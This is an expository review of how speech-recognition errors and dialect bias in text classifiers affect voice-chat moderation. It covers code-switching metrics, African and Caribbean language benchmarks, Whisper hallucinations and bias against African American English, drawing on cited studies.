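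Doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17% (2^-0.269 ≈ 0.83), and doubling the size of the model cuts it by about 16% (2^-0.255 ≈ 0.84). *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for an emergency-call system in the Caribbean, cites the law as proof that more data helps more than a larger model does, but a difference of one percentage point per doubling is too small to support that. Under the same law, halving the error rate through data alone would take about 13 times as many recordings, so a team with 40 hours would need more than 500.

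That figure is an extrapolation, because Madden and colleagues tested only 20, 35 and 40 hours. Going from 20 hours to 40 cut Tiny's error rate by 11% and Medium's by 25%, from 40% to 30%. The formula assumes the same proportional cut for every model size, so it probably understates how much additional Patois data would help a large model.

All of the recordings are music, so they give platforms only limited evidence about conversation. Instruments and drawn-out vowels make lyrics hard to transcribe in any language, and Madden and colleagues did not test Whisper on English songs, so some of the 89% may be due to the music. In other ways songs are easier to transcribe than conversation, because singers rehearse, choruses repeat and studios use good microphones. A model trained on songs could therefore do worse with someone talking over gunfire in a video game.

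Galbraith and colleagues argue that keeping to standard English takes effort, so people under stress move towards the creole end of the continuum. They have not yet tested their design on real emergency calls. If the argument is right, a Jamaican player will tend to speak the most Patois in a heated match, when insults and threats are also most likely.

### Measuring code-switching

A bilingual player may speak two languages that the software supports and still get a poor transcript. WER can conceal this, because it does not record which language the wrong words belonged to. Researchers therefore use additional measures, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a player says:

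"I told him to wait, pero es idiota, so watch the door."

The Spanish part means "but he's an idiot". The Code-Mixing Index (CMI) measures how evenly an utterance is divided between languages:

CMI = 100 × (1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u))

Here n is the total number of words, u is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names, and max(wᵢ) is the number of words in the most common language. Of the 12 words in the player's sentence, nine are English and three are Spanish, so its CMI is 100 × (1 − 9/12), or 25. A sentence in one language scores 0, and one divided equally between two languages scores 50.

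The index ignores the order of the words, so researchers also count switch points, the words whose language differs from that of the word before. This sentence has two, "pero" and "so". The switch-entry error rate is the share of these words that the software gets wrong. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, define it along with a broader version that includes the neighbouring words. Now imagine two transcripts of the sentence:

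- Transcript A: "I told them to wait, pero es idiota, so watch a floor."
- Transcript B: "I told him to wait, Pedro is idle, so watch the door."

| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 3/12 = 25% | 3/12 = 25% |
| English words wrong | 3/9 = 33% | 0/9 = 0% |
| Spanish words wrong | 0/3 = 0% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Switch-entry error rate | 0/2 = 0% | 1/2 = 50% |

The two transcripts have the same WER, but only transcript B has lost the insult. It also reads like a normal English sentence, so a moderator who saw it would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

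As with the accented speeches in VoxPopuli, a small share of the words in a collection has little effect on its average error rate. If 90% of the words are English and 10% are Spanish, cutting the English error rate by 10 points lowers the average as much as cutting the Spanish rate by 90 points, so anyone trying to improve the average will work on the English.

### English and Yoruba

Okocha and Grant applied these measures to 2,000 short utterances that mix English with Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. They tested eleven systems, counting Whisper once with the language set to English and once with automatic language detection. Three audio language models made more errors than there were words, one of them partly because it copied its instructions into about a third of its transcripts. The other eight systems got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong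 and 97% to 99% of the Yoruba words.

The overall word error rate (WER) obscured the gap between English and Yoruba. Nvidia's Parakeet had the best WER, 66.1%, but made errors in 34% of the English words and 99% of the Yoruba words. The overall figure falls about halfway between the two because the collection contains roughly equal amounts of each language. When Okocha and Grant ranked the systems by WER, the order was similar to a ranking by errors in English (a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order) but unrelated to a ranking by errors in Yoruba (−0.10). A platform that chose its software by WER would therefore have selected for accuracy in English but not in Yoruba.

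Kimi-Audio, an audio language model, came closest to Parakeet overall, with a WER of 66.2%. It did slightly better than Parakeet on the words at switch points, getting 67% of them wrong compared with 69%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one example, a speaker said "mo love airports, but mo hate flying", where "mo" is Yoruba for "I". Kimi-Audio transcribed it perfectly. Parakeet didn't recognize "mo", which led it to get the English words on either side wrong too, and it wrote "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying".

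The systems got 95% to 100% of words wrong just after the speaker switched from English to Yoruba, but only 40% to 53% just after a switch back. Okocha and Grant treat this as a separate type of failure, in which the software tends to stay in English. A simpler explanation is that the systems got nearly all Yoruba words wrong, wherever they came in a sentence. Switching does seem to add errors, since the systems missed 40% to 53% of English words just after a switch and 33% to 46% of English words in general, but it adds far fewer than their poor recognition of Yoruba does.

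Some of these systems were unlikely to transcribe Yoruba well, because Nvidia built this version of Parakeet for English only and one of the two Whisper runs was fixed to English. The near-total failure shows what a platform would get from using an English system on Yoruba speech, but it doesn't show how well a system trained on Yoruba could do.

### Results across Africa

*AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) included systems that do support African languages. It collected 61 hours of code-switched speech in 16 languages and varieties from YouTube videos and podcasts, with transcripts by native speakers. It has so far tested five systems on 12 of the languages. Sahara V2.5, a system designed for African speech, had the lowest average error rate, at 35.93%. Omnilingual averaged 51%, Google's Gemini 3.6 55% and ElevenLabs' transcription service 56%. On the Yoruba recordings,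 Sahara V2.5 had an error rate of 46%, compared with 70% or more for the other four systems.

Despite its wide coverage, Omnilingual had an error rate of 85% for Luganda, which millions of Ugandans speak. Sahara V2.5 had an error rate of 44%. The previous version of Sahara had averaged 60%, worse than any of the general-purpose systems, and the improvement between versions was larger than the differences among its competitors. Ashungafac and colleagues, who work for Sahara's maker, Intron Health, attribute the improvement to training on African speech, but they have not published the training details others would need to check this.

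Even these error rates are optimistic, because the researchers gave each system the main language of every utterance. The systems therefore did not have to identify the language, the step that went wrong in Cameroon. A platform would rarely know the main language of each voice chat clip in advance.

Ashungafac and colleagues examined individual transcripts and found that some systems dropped the second language altogether. In one Swahili recording, a builder describes plastering a house and repeatedly uses the English term "plaster work". Omnilingual left it out every time and produced fluent Swahili with no sign that anything was missing. The missing phrases account for only a few of the recording's 33 words, so the omission has little effect on the error rate. If a speaker used English only for an insult, the same behaviour would remove the insult from the transcript.

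The amount of mixing does not explain which languages were hardest. Nigerian Pidgin had the lowest CMI in the collection, 4, although software cannot clearly separate English words from the rest of an English-based pidgin. Its average error rate of 38% was close to that of Swahili, which had a CMI of 26. Wolof speakers switched languages more often per second than Swahili speakers, yet Sahara V2.5 had a lower error rate on Wolof (28%) than on Swahili (34%). Ashungafac and colleagues report about five switches per utterance for Wolof and ten for Swahili, the highest count, but the Wolof clips average about 8 seconds and the Swahili clips about 22.

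Both grammar and vocabulary caused transcription errors in one Nigerian Pidgin recording, which contains the sentence "I dey do am professionally now", meaning "I do it professionally now". Gemini and ElevenLabs transcribed the sentence correctly, but Sahara V2.5 dropped "dey", which marks an ongoing or habitual action, and Omnilingual turned the statement into "are you doing professionally now". For an earlier word, "gats" (roughly "have to"), the systems wrote "gatz", "Gas" and "guys". Ashungafac and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "gats" and say every system got the later sentence right, but their own transcripts include the Sahara and Omnilingual errors.

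### When both languages are well supported

Results are much better for widely taught languages. *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 1,212 workplace requests that mix English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. The best was ElevenLabs' Scribe, with error rates from 2% for Spanish to 7% for Mandarin. Compared with single-language versions of the requests, switching added at most about 5 percentage points to the error rates of the three strongest systems.

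ElevenLabs' Scribe did well here and averaged 56% on the African recordings, which suggests that mixing two languages is not a great obstacle when the software handles both well. But the recordings differ in other ways. Gupta and colleagues made those in CoSE-E by using a language model to write the sentences and an ElevenLabs speech generator to read them aloud. They therefore contain no hesitations or background noise, and Scribe may have benefited because the voices came from the same company. People who switch languages while shouting at teammates would probably be harder to transcribe.

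Whisper failed even under these easy conditions. With the language setting on automatic, as a company with bilingual users would have to leave it, Whisper picked one language for the whole request and translated the rest into English, although the researchers had asked for a transcript. Its error rate was 16% for Spanish, 62% for German and 149% for Mandarin. Translation might preserve the gist of a threat, but a filter for a particular Spanish insult would not find it in an English paraphrase.

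Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the amount of mixing predicts errors, and found that CMI had almost no predictive value. The number of switches raised the chance of an error in French and English requests for six of the seven systems in that comparison, even after the researchers allowed for length, but the effect was inconsistent in the other languages. This fits the African results, in which the choice of languages mattered more than how much people mixed them.

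Most of the additional errors did not change the meaning. Gupta and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each request, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. Switching languages significantly raised WER in 63% of their comparisons, but made the answers significantly worse in only 15%. When an answer did change, the cause was usually a single mistranscribed item, such as a name or number. For example, systems that transcribed the computer name "host-2854" correctly in all-English and all-French requests produced strings like "host2win54" in the mixed version. A moderation decision can also depend on a single word, such as a slur.

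### When a spelling counts as an error

Word error rate counts any spelling that differs from the reference as an error, such as "tes" for "test" in African American English. The problem is greater for Cameroon Pidgin and Camfranglais, which have no standard spelling, and for Patois, which Jamaicans spell in many ways.

Ebika's recordings include the sentence "price fo petrol don climb again" ("the price of petrol has gone up again"), which Whisper transcribed as "price for petrodon climb again". That is three errors in six words, but one of them is only "for" in place of "fo". For another sentence about fuel prices, in Camfranglais, Whisper set to French got every word right. Its error rate was still 14%, because it wrote "gonflé" with the accent mark that standard French requires and the reference had "gonfle".

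One way to reduce the effect of spelling differences is to count wrong letters instead of wrong words, so that "for" in place of "fo" counts as one wrong letter. By this measure, Whisper's best error rate for Cameroon Pidgin falls from 67% to 32%. Ebika does not separate spelling differences from real mistakes, but with about one letter in three wrong, harmless variants like "fo" can't account for most of the errors.

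Error rates also depend on normalization, which converts different spellings of a word to a single form before scoring. Ashungafac and colleagues had linguists write rules for each of the 12 languages they tested, and native speakers checked them. Some cases are still hard to settle. The reference transcript for one Amharic recording has "Williams College" in Latin letters. Two systems recognized the words but wrote them in the Ethiopic script that Amharic uses, and the scoring counted that as an error. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with Mandarin. Gemini wrote traditional Chinese characters where the references had simplified ones, and converting them cut its error rate from 17% to 9%.

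Scoring that tolerates too many spelling differences hides real mistakes. Written Yoruba uses marks for tone and vowel quality, and without them "igba" could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg". Ashungafac and colleagues therefore keep the marks when they score a transcript. Okocha and Grant scored transcripts both ways, and the error rates differed by 0.1 points for Parakeet and 1.9 for Kimi-Audio. The marks explain almost none of the failure on Yoruba in their study, because the systems rarely produced a word close enough to the correct one for its marks to matter.

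Spelling can also affect moderation even when a transcript is scored as correct. A Jamaican reader would take "mi a go kill yuh" and "me a guh kill yu" as the same sentence, but a text classifier receives two different strings and may have been trained on only one of them, or neither.

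## How a transcription error becomes a wrong moderation decision

Most transcription errors don't change a cascade's decision. The text filter will give a sentence almost the same score if the software writes "the corner" for "that corner", but a threat may get through if it writes "call you" for "kill you". Word error rate (WER) counts each mistake as one error, a weakness that Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) criticize in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*.

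*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that about 60% of transcription errors substituted one word for another. About half of these substitutions affected content words, such as nouns and verbs, and most of the rest affected words like "the" and "he". The content-word substitutions, roughly three in ten of all errors, are the most likely to change a moderation decision. They can cause a system to flag harmless speech or miss harmful speech.

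### Harmless words heard as taboo words

A single mistranscribed word can cause harmless speech to be flagged. Much of the evidence comes from children's videos, where nearly every obscenity in a transcript must be a mistake. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected 7,013 English-language videos from about two dozen YouTube channels for children, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. For each video, they took YouTube's automatic captions, generated by Google's software, and made a second transcript with Amazon's.

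The researchers then searched the transcripts for 1,301 taboo words, drawn from an online collection of offensive terms and a field study of children's swearing. They had removed any word that occurred at least five times in Disney and Pixar films rated suitable for everyone. Many of the remaining words can be innocent, such as "ho" in a video about Santa Claus, so the researchers picked out 16 that are always inappropriate for children. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of the 16 in one of its transcripts. Amazon's software produced most of them, 813 compared with 57 for Google's. For five of the worst words, two annotators listened to a total of 100 randomly chosen passages where the transcript contained the word, and found that nobody had said it in any of them.

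Most of the errors replaced a word with one that sounds similar. "Crab" and "craft" became "crap", a doll's "beach towel" became a "bitch towel", and "strong and brave like Heracles" became "strong and rape like Heracles". Amazon's software often gave the wrong word a high confidence score, so a platform could not remove these errors just by ignoring words with low scores.

Ramesh and colleagues list second-language speakers among the causes of transcription errors, along with background music, songs, baby talk and children's voices. They did not count the errors from each cause, so the study gives no error rate for accented speech. They also did not run a moderation filter on the transcripts. A simple word list would flag all of these videos, but a classifier that considers context might allow "crap" in a video about paper flowers.

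Researchers tested whether context could repair the errors. They hid each taboo word and had language models choose the most likely replacement from a set of similar words. The best model restored the correct word in 25% of Amazon's errors and 28% of Google's, even though the test included only errors that a single word could fix. Language models can have the same bias as the speech software. The language model BERT, for example, rated "porn" as more likely than "corn" to complete the sentence "I love ___".

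These figures are from early 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the count with current software, so today's rate could be much lower. The errors still occur, though. In 2025 a garage in Motherwell, Scotland, left a customer a voicemail inviting her to see its new cars. Apple's software transcribed it with an insult and a question about whether she had "been able to have sex". According to BBC's *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail*, the caller may have said "sixth", as in the sixth of March. Peter Bell, a speech technology researcher at the University of Edinburgh, heard the recording and thought the caller's Scottish accent might have contributed, but he considered the phone line, the background noise and the scripted delivery more likely causes.

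### Slurs and threats that disappear

When transcription software replaces a slur with a harmless word, the filter may miss a real violation. For *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024), An, Lee and colleagues had ten volunteers read 300 hateful and non-hateful sentences aloud in quiet surroundings. Whisper's word error rate was 17.5% over all words but 30.3% over the words that annotators had marked as the reason a sentence was hateful. In one recording, Whisper transcribed an ethnic slur as "cake".

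The researchers also had a speech generator read the same sentences. Whisper made fewer errors on the synthetic voice, but the gap remained, with error rates of 8.5% over all words and 18.3% over the hateful ones. Hateful words therefore seem harder to transcribe even when the delivery is steady and the recording is clean, possibly because training transcripts contain few slurs or replace them with asterisks. The generator may also have mispronounced some of the slurs.

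Losing these words did less damage to moderation than one might expect. Whisper lost far more of the hateful words in the human recordings than in the synthetic ones, but when An and colleagues ran the transcripts through a text classifier, it judged 77% of the human recordings correctly and 75% of the synthetic ones. The difference is six clips and may be due to chance. Many hateful sentences contain several incriminating words, so the classifier can still flag a sentence after Whisper has transcribed a slur as "cake". If a player shouts a single insult and Whisper gets it wrong, the classifier has no other incriminating word to detect. The study's human recordings averaged more than ten seconds, and it did not compare accents.

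A transcript can also keep every important word and still change who is threatening whom. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the example of "The cat is chasing the mouse" becoming "The cat chased by the mouse". Suppose a Jamaican player reports a threat by saying "im a go kill mi" ("he's going to kill me"). If the software transcribes the particle "a" as "I", it might produce "him I go kill me", which makes the victim look like the aggressor. Such an error can cause a false flag or hide a real threat, depending on which way it reverses the roles.

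### Text that nobody said

Misheard words usually sound like what the speaker said. In *Lost in Transcription*, for example, "A millimeter" becomes "Miller made her". Invented text, which researchers call hallucination, is unrelated to what the speaker said. Whisper produces it because its second half works like a language model, predicting each word from the audio and the words it has already written. When the audio contains little usable information, Whisper tends to write text that is common in its training data.

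In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested 13,140 segments of interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each segment in April 2023 and again in May, because invented text usually changes from one run to the next. They checked the differences by hand and found invented text in 1.4% of segments. The true figure may be higher, since the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

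Most invented passages were harmless, but 19% contained violence, sexual content or demographic stereotypes. One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". At these rates, about 25 clips in every 10,000 would contain invented text that a filter might well flag.

The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses are a likely reason, because they leave the software with stretches of background noise. Pauses and other silence took up 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia and 15% from the others. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that second-language speakers, who may also hesitate more, could face the same problem. They found no reliable effect of race or first language in their own data, but only 27 participants were African American, and the estimate for first language was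 too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments that had produced made-up text still did so. Software from five other companies produced none on the same segments. The researchers took this as a sign that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, and other systems might fail on different ones.

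Later tests have found that newer speech recognition systems also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise. The design of the system seems to matter. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two Nvidia systems on 10,058 recordings, including 1,000 of accented speech. They flagged 185 transcripts from one system and 116 from the other as suspect, nearly all because they shared no four-word sequence with the correct text. A language model judged only one and eight of these, respectively, to be fluent inventions. The rest were mostly ordinary errors in short sentences. Allowing for inventions that the initial flagging missed, the worse system's rate was probably around 0.4%.

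Noise is a particular concern in games, where an open microphone picks up gunfire and keyboards. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. About a third of these outputs were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper learned from online videos. No filter would block those, but another output was an obscene threat of violence against the listener. A platform that transcribed every open microphone might flag someone who had not spoken.

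Some evidence suggests that accent also affects how many words the software adds. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken in Indian-accented English, ten times its rate on American English. A smaller Whisper model inserted 1.5 and the newest group of systems at most 3.1, so the accent alone does not explain the result. The Indian-accented sample had only 511 utterances, and Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats a word hundreds of times, so a few such transcripts could account for much of the difference. This repetition would trigger a moderation filter only if the repeated word were one the filter looks for, such as "kill".

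Removing silence before transcription prevents most invented text. When Barański and colleagues combined speech with other sounds, a good voice detector cut the share of transcripts with invented or looping text from 21% to 0.2%. Training the software to output nothing when no one speaks is riskier. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compared the original Whisper with versions that a Malaysian group had trained further, partly on recordings without speech. Whisper's large-v3 wrote words for 62% of silent clips, and the best Malaysian version did so for only 17%. But that version correctly transcribed only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the model it was built from, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. In moderation, this would replace false flags with missed violations, since people often repeat an insult.

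Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of a voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. A speech generator produced the spoken phrases, so the test does not show how well the model would recover them from speakers with different accents.

### Speech in the wrong language

When speech recognition software chooses the wrong language, violations usually go undetected. Whisper turned Ebika's Cameroon Pidgin into a jumble of scripts in which a threat would have been lost. A slur can also be lost when the software translates speech instead of transcribing it.

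Setting the language in advance does not always keep the transcript in that language. Koenecke and colleagues set Whisper to English and still got some transcripts in other languages. One was an accurate transcript of a speaker who had switched to Ukrainian. Another was an invented passage in Chinese that repeated a phrase and ended with "thanks for watching". They excluded such cases from their 1.4% figure.

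In Malaysia, a sentence may move between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. Zolkepli writes that developers there prefer Whisper because it copes when the language changes partway through a clip. Gupta and colleagues found that it struggled with such changes in workplace requests. The two accounts may reflect different versions of Whisper or different language pairs, so a platform would need to test it on the language mixtures its own users speak.

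Transcription errors can also cause false flags. Mandarin speakers often fill a pause with "nèi ge" ("that one"), which sounds similar to a racial slur in English. Software that expects English could transcribe this as the slur, and a filter working as intended would flag a word the speaker never used. How often this happens in moderation is unknown.

### Why key words matter more than the average

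The following figures are invented for illustration. Two groups of players, A and B, each produce 10,000 clips, including 200 violations. Every violation contains one key word, such as a slur. The text filter catches 90% of the violations whose key word is transcribed correctly and none of the others. The key word is transcribed correctly in 95% of group A's violations and 70% of group B's. Mistranscribed harmless words cause more false flags for group B, whose false positive rate is 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for group A.

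| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations whose key word survives | 190 | 140 |
| Violations caught | 171 | 126 |
| Violations missed | 29 | 74 |
| Harmless clips flagged | 108 | 137 |
| Precision | 61% | 48% |

For group A, the system catches 200 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 171 violations, and its precision is 171 / (171 + 108), or 61%. It misses more than twice as many violations in group B, and more than half of its flags there are wrong. People who talk mainly with others in group B are therefore less protected from abuse and more likely to face a penalty they don't deserve.

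Moderation depends more on errors in key words than on average WER, which would barely reflect the difference between these groups. If the clips average 15 words, each group speaks 150,000 words. The transcripts lose 60 key words from group B and 10 from group A, a difference of 50. If one wrong word causes each of group B's 29 additional false flags, then 79 errors account for the whole difference in moderation, or about 0.05% of the words. Group A's WER could be 20% and group B's 20.05%. Group B's WER could also be ten points higher with no effect on moderation, if all the extra errors were in words like "the" and "um".

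A better text filter would not help much either. Even a perfect filter could catch only the violations whose key words appear in the transcript, which is 190 in group A and 140 in group B. The gap between the groups would grow from 45 caught violations to 50.

The example probably exaggerates how many violations real filters would miss in longer speech, because the results of An and colleagues suggest that a classifier can often recognize a hateful sentence after losing one of its words. Word error rate (WER) is still useful, since software that makes more errors on a group's speech will usually lose more of the key words too. But a platform has to count the lost key words directly to know how many there are.

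### What correcting the transcripts changes

If mishearing caused most false flags, correcting the transcripts should remove them. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, a dataset of short audio clips in 30 languages with automatic transcripts and toxicity labels. Three of the researchers listened to every clip in each language, judged whether it was toxic and noted whether it mentioned a group, such as women, Muslims or Black people. They also corrected the transcripts, 21% of which contained errors.

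The study focused on group mentions because text filters often mistake them for abuse. One Spanish speaker, for example, said that a very bad man had killed many Jews, which the annotators judged harmless. The researchers compared four classifiers:

| Classifier | How it works | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| ETOX | Looks for words on a list | Transcript |
| Detoxify | Neural network trained on written comments | Transcript |
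| MuTox-ASR | Neural network trained on speech and text | Transcript |
| MuTox | Neural network trained on speech and text | Transcript and audio |

With corrected transcripts, the three classifiers that relied on text became slightly more accurate overall, but their false positive rates on clips that mentioned a group hardly changed. Bell and colleagues conclude that these false flags come from the classifiers and that better transcription would do little to reduce them.

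With access to the audio, MuTox had a lower false positive rate on clips that mentioned a group than on clips that didn't, while MuTox-ASR, which lacked the audio, had a higher one. MuTox flagged none of the harmless clips that mentioned Muslims, but MuTox-ASR flagged these more often than clips that mentioned no group. Both models flagged clips that mentioned Black people more often than clips that mentioned no group, and clips that mentioned white people more often still, though the increases were smaller with audio.

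Detoxify avoided this bias using only text, so audio is not required. MuTox had the lowest score of the four on a measure that combines precision and recall. It probably flagged fewer clips overall, which would help explain its low false positive rate. That would not explain why the rate fell further when a clip mentioned a group. The researchers did not test whether any of the differences could be due to chance.

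The labels were often uncertain. The clips lasted only two to eight seconds, and many came from sermons or Bible readings, so the three annotators could not always tell a threat from a quotation. At first, all three agreed about toxicity on only 66% of clips. A majority vote settled most of the rest.

The study's main limitation is that it measured which groups people talked about, not how the speakers sounded. Annotators were told not to guess a speaker's identity, and they usually answered "cannot say" when a clip contained a slur that some speakers have reclaimed. The results therefore don't show whether better transcripts would reduce false flags for people who speak African American English or Patois. English and Spanish are also among the best-supported languages, and 79% of the transcripts were already correct. Bell and colleagues expect that transcription could matter more in languages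 that software recognizes poorly. In Okocha and Grant's tests, for example, so little of the Yoruba was transcribed correctly that even an unbiased text filter would have had almost nothing to classify.

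## Why dialect is flagged even when the transcript is right

Even with a correct transcript, a text classifier can misjudge what the words mean. In Bell and colleagues' study, some classifiers did this with harmless mentions of a group. Text classifiers can also penalize a dialect. Most of the evidence comes from filters for written text, especially tweets, but one study applied such filters to transcripts of speech.

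### How a classifier learns to penalize a dialect

Developers train text classifiers on messages labelled by people, often crowdworkers who see one short message at a time and know nothing about its author. An annotator unfamiliar with African American English (AAE) may take "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult, although "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran this sentence through Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool. The sentence scored 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%.

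A classifier trained on such labels extends the mistake to new messages. Suppose, to take invented figures, that annotators label 10% of all messages offensive, but 40% of those with the AAE word "finna" ("about to") and 40% of those with "talmbout" ("talking about"). The odds that a message is offensive are then 1 to 9 in general and 6 to 9 if it contains one of these words. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence will multiply the odds by six for each of them. For "what you talmbout, we finna win", it does this twice:

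1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%, even though the sentence contains no offensive words. Most real classifiers account for words that tend to occur together, so they would probably give a lower score, but biased labels still raise their scores.

Sap and colleagues looked for this pattern in two collections of labelled tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech filters. They estimated from the wording how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. Subject matter may explain part of the link. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in the second collection were both associated with AAE and unusually likely to be labelled abusive.

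Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in language typical of white users ("white-aligned" tweets). The second wrongly labelled 26% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive white-aligned tweets. It also passed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE. The effect is much like setting a lower threshold for flagging AAE.

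About three quarters of the tweets in the first collection were labelled "offensive", so these false positive rates don't apply to everyday conversation. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained one classifier on each of five labelled collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used, and tested them on ordinary tweets. The classifier trained on the first of those two labelled 17.3% of tweets by likely AAE users as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by likely white users. All five classifiers assigned at least one type of violation more often to the AAE users' tweets. The only significant difference in the other direction was in one classifier's "racism" category, which it assigned to 0.1% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.3% of the white users'.

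Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label AAE differently if they knew what it was. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The first group said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third.

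Missing context therefore seems to account for some of the offensive labels. Part of the drop may instead come from workers softening their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced after reading about race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not compare their answers with those of AAE speakers. It shows that the labels depend on what annotators know, but it does not establish which labels were correct.

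### Reclaimed slurs

Many African Americans use the form of the n-word that ends in "-a" to mean "friend" or "man", though it remains offensive when an outsider uses it. Perspective gave "Wussup" followed by this word a toxicity score of 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!" A text classifier receives the word but no information about who is speaking to whom. If most examples of the word in its training data are labeled offensive, it will score a greeting between friends like an attack.

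The error mainly affects AAE speakers, because they use the word much more often. Davidson and colleagues found it in about 2.25% of tweets by likely AAE users and 0.15% of tweets by likely white users. A filter that ignored the word entirely would miss its use as an insult.

Speech may make the problem worse. Someone who drops the "r" at the end of words can pronounce the "-a" and "-er" forms alike, so speech recognition software has to pick a spelling. If it writes "-er", the classifier loses one of the few clues in the text that the speaker meant no harm.

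### Toxicity tools on transcripts of speech

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, came closest to testing this on speech. They took 64,493 sentences from CORAAL, the collection of interviews with Black Americans that Koenecke and colleagues used, and 19,304 from Buckeye, a collection of interviews with white people in central Ohio. People had transcribed both by hand, so speech recognition errors could not affect the results. Three of the six tools they tested score toxicity: Perspective, Detoxify and a version of Detoxify that its developers had adjusted to reduce bias. The other three measure whether a text has a positive or negative tone.

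The researchers counted how many expressions in each sentence appear in a dictionary of more than 1,800 AAE entries. They then estimated how these expressions affect the toxicity score, controlling for grammar and word categories such as swearing. Sentences with more AAE expressions scored higher on all three toxicity tools, with a coefficient of 0.33 for Perspective, 0.21 for the adjusted Detoxify and 0.18 for the original. On a set of tweets, Perspective's coefficient for AAE expressions was 0.22, well below the 0.86 for swear words.

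Resende and colleagues also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings where one scored among the worst 2.5% and the other among the best 2.5%, and found 243 in the interviews. The worse-scoring sentence had more AAE expressions in 77% of these pairs and fewer in 12%. In a third dataset, of film reviews on YouTube, the figures were 48% and 37%. Of the study's datasets, the reviews are the closest to a real cascade because their text came from YouTube's automatic captions.

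The tools seem to penalize certain expressions in speech, but the study does not show that they would flag Black speakers more often than white speakers. The dictionary's expressions were just as common in the white interviews as in the Black ones, at a little under one per sentence, so many of them must be in general use. Once the researchers had allowed for wording, the scores did not differ significantly between the two sets of interviews. The 77% figure combines all six tools, and some of it may reflect sentence length, since a longer sentence is more likely to contain one of the dictionary's expressions.

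### Is it just profanity?

Some of these gaps could arise because the AAE samples contain more profanity. The difference in how often the n-word appears supports this. Davidson and colleagues also found "bitch" in 1.7% of tweets by likely AAE users and 0.5% of tweets by likely white users. On a platform that bans swearing, many of the extra flags would be correct.

The objection is strongest against studies that compare unmatched samples. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) used toxic-bert, a widely used model, to score 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. Ghimire calculated false positive rates as if all 20,000 tweets were harmless, while acknowledging that some might be toxic. The gap therefore combines the model's bias with any real difference between the samples.

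Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of dialect from that of profanity by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either "bitch" or the "-a" form of the n-word. The gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear. Resende and colleagues repeated their analysis after removing every sentence that contained any of 363 swear words, and the results did not change significantly. Profanity therefore probably explains only part of the gap on Twitter.

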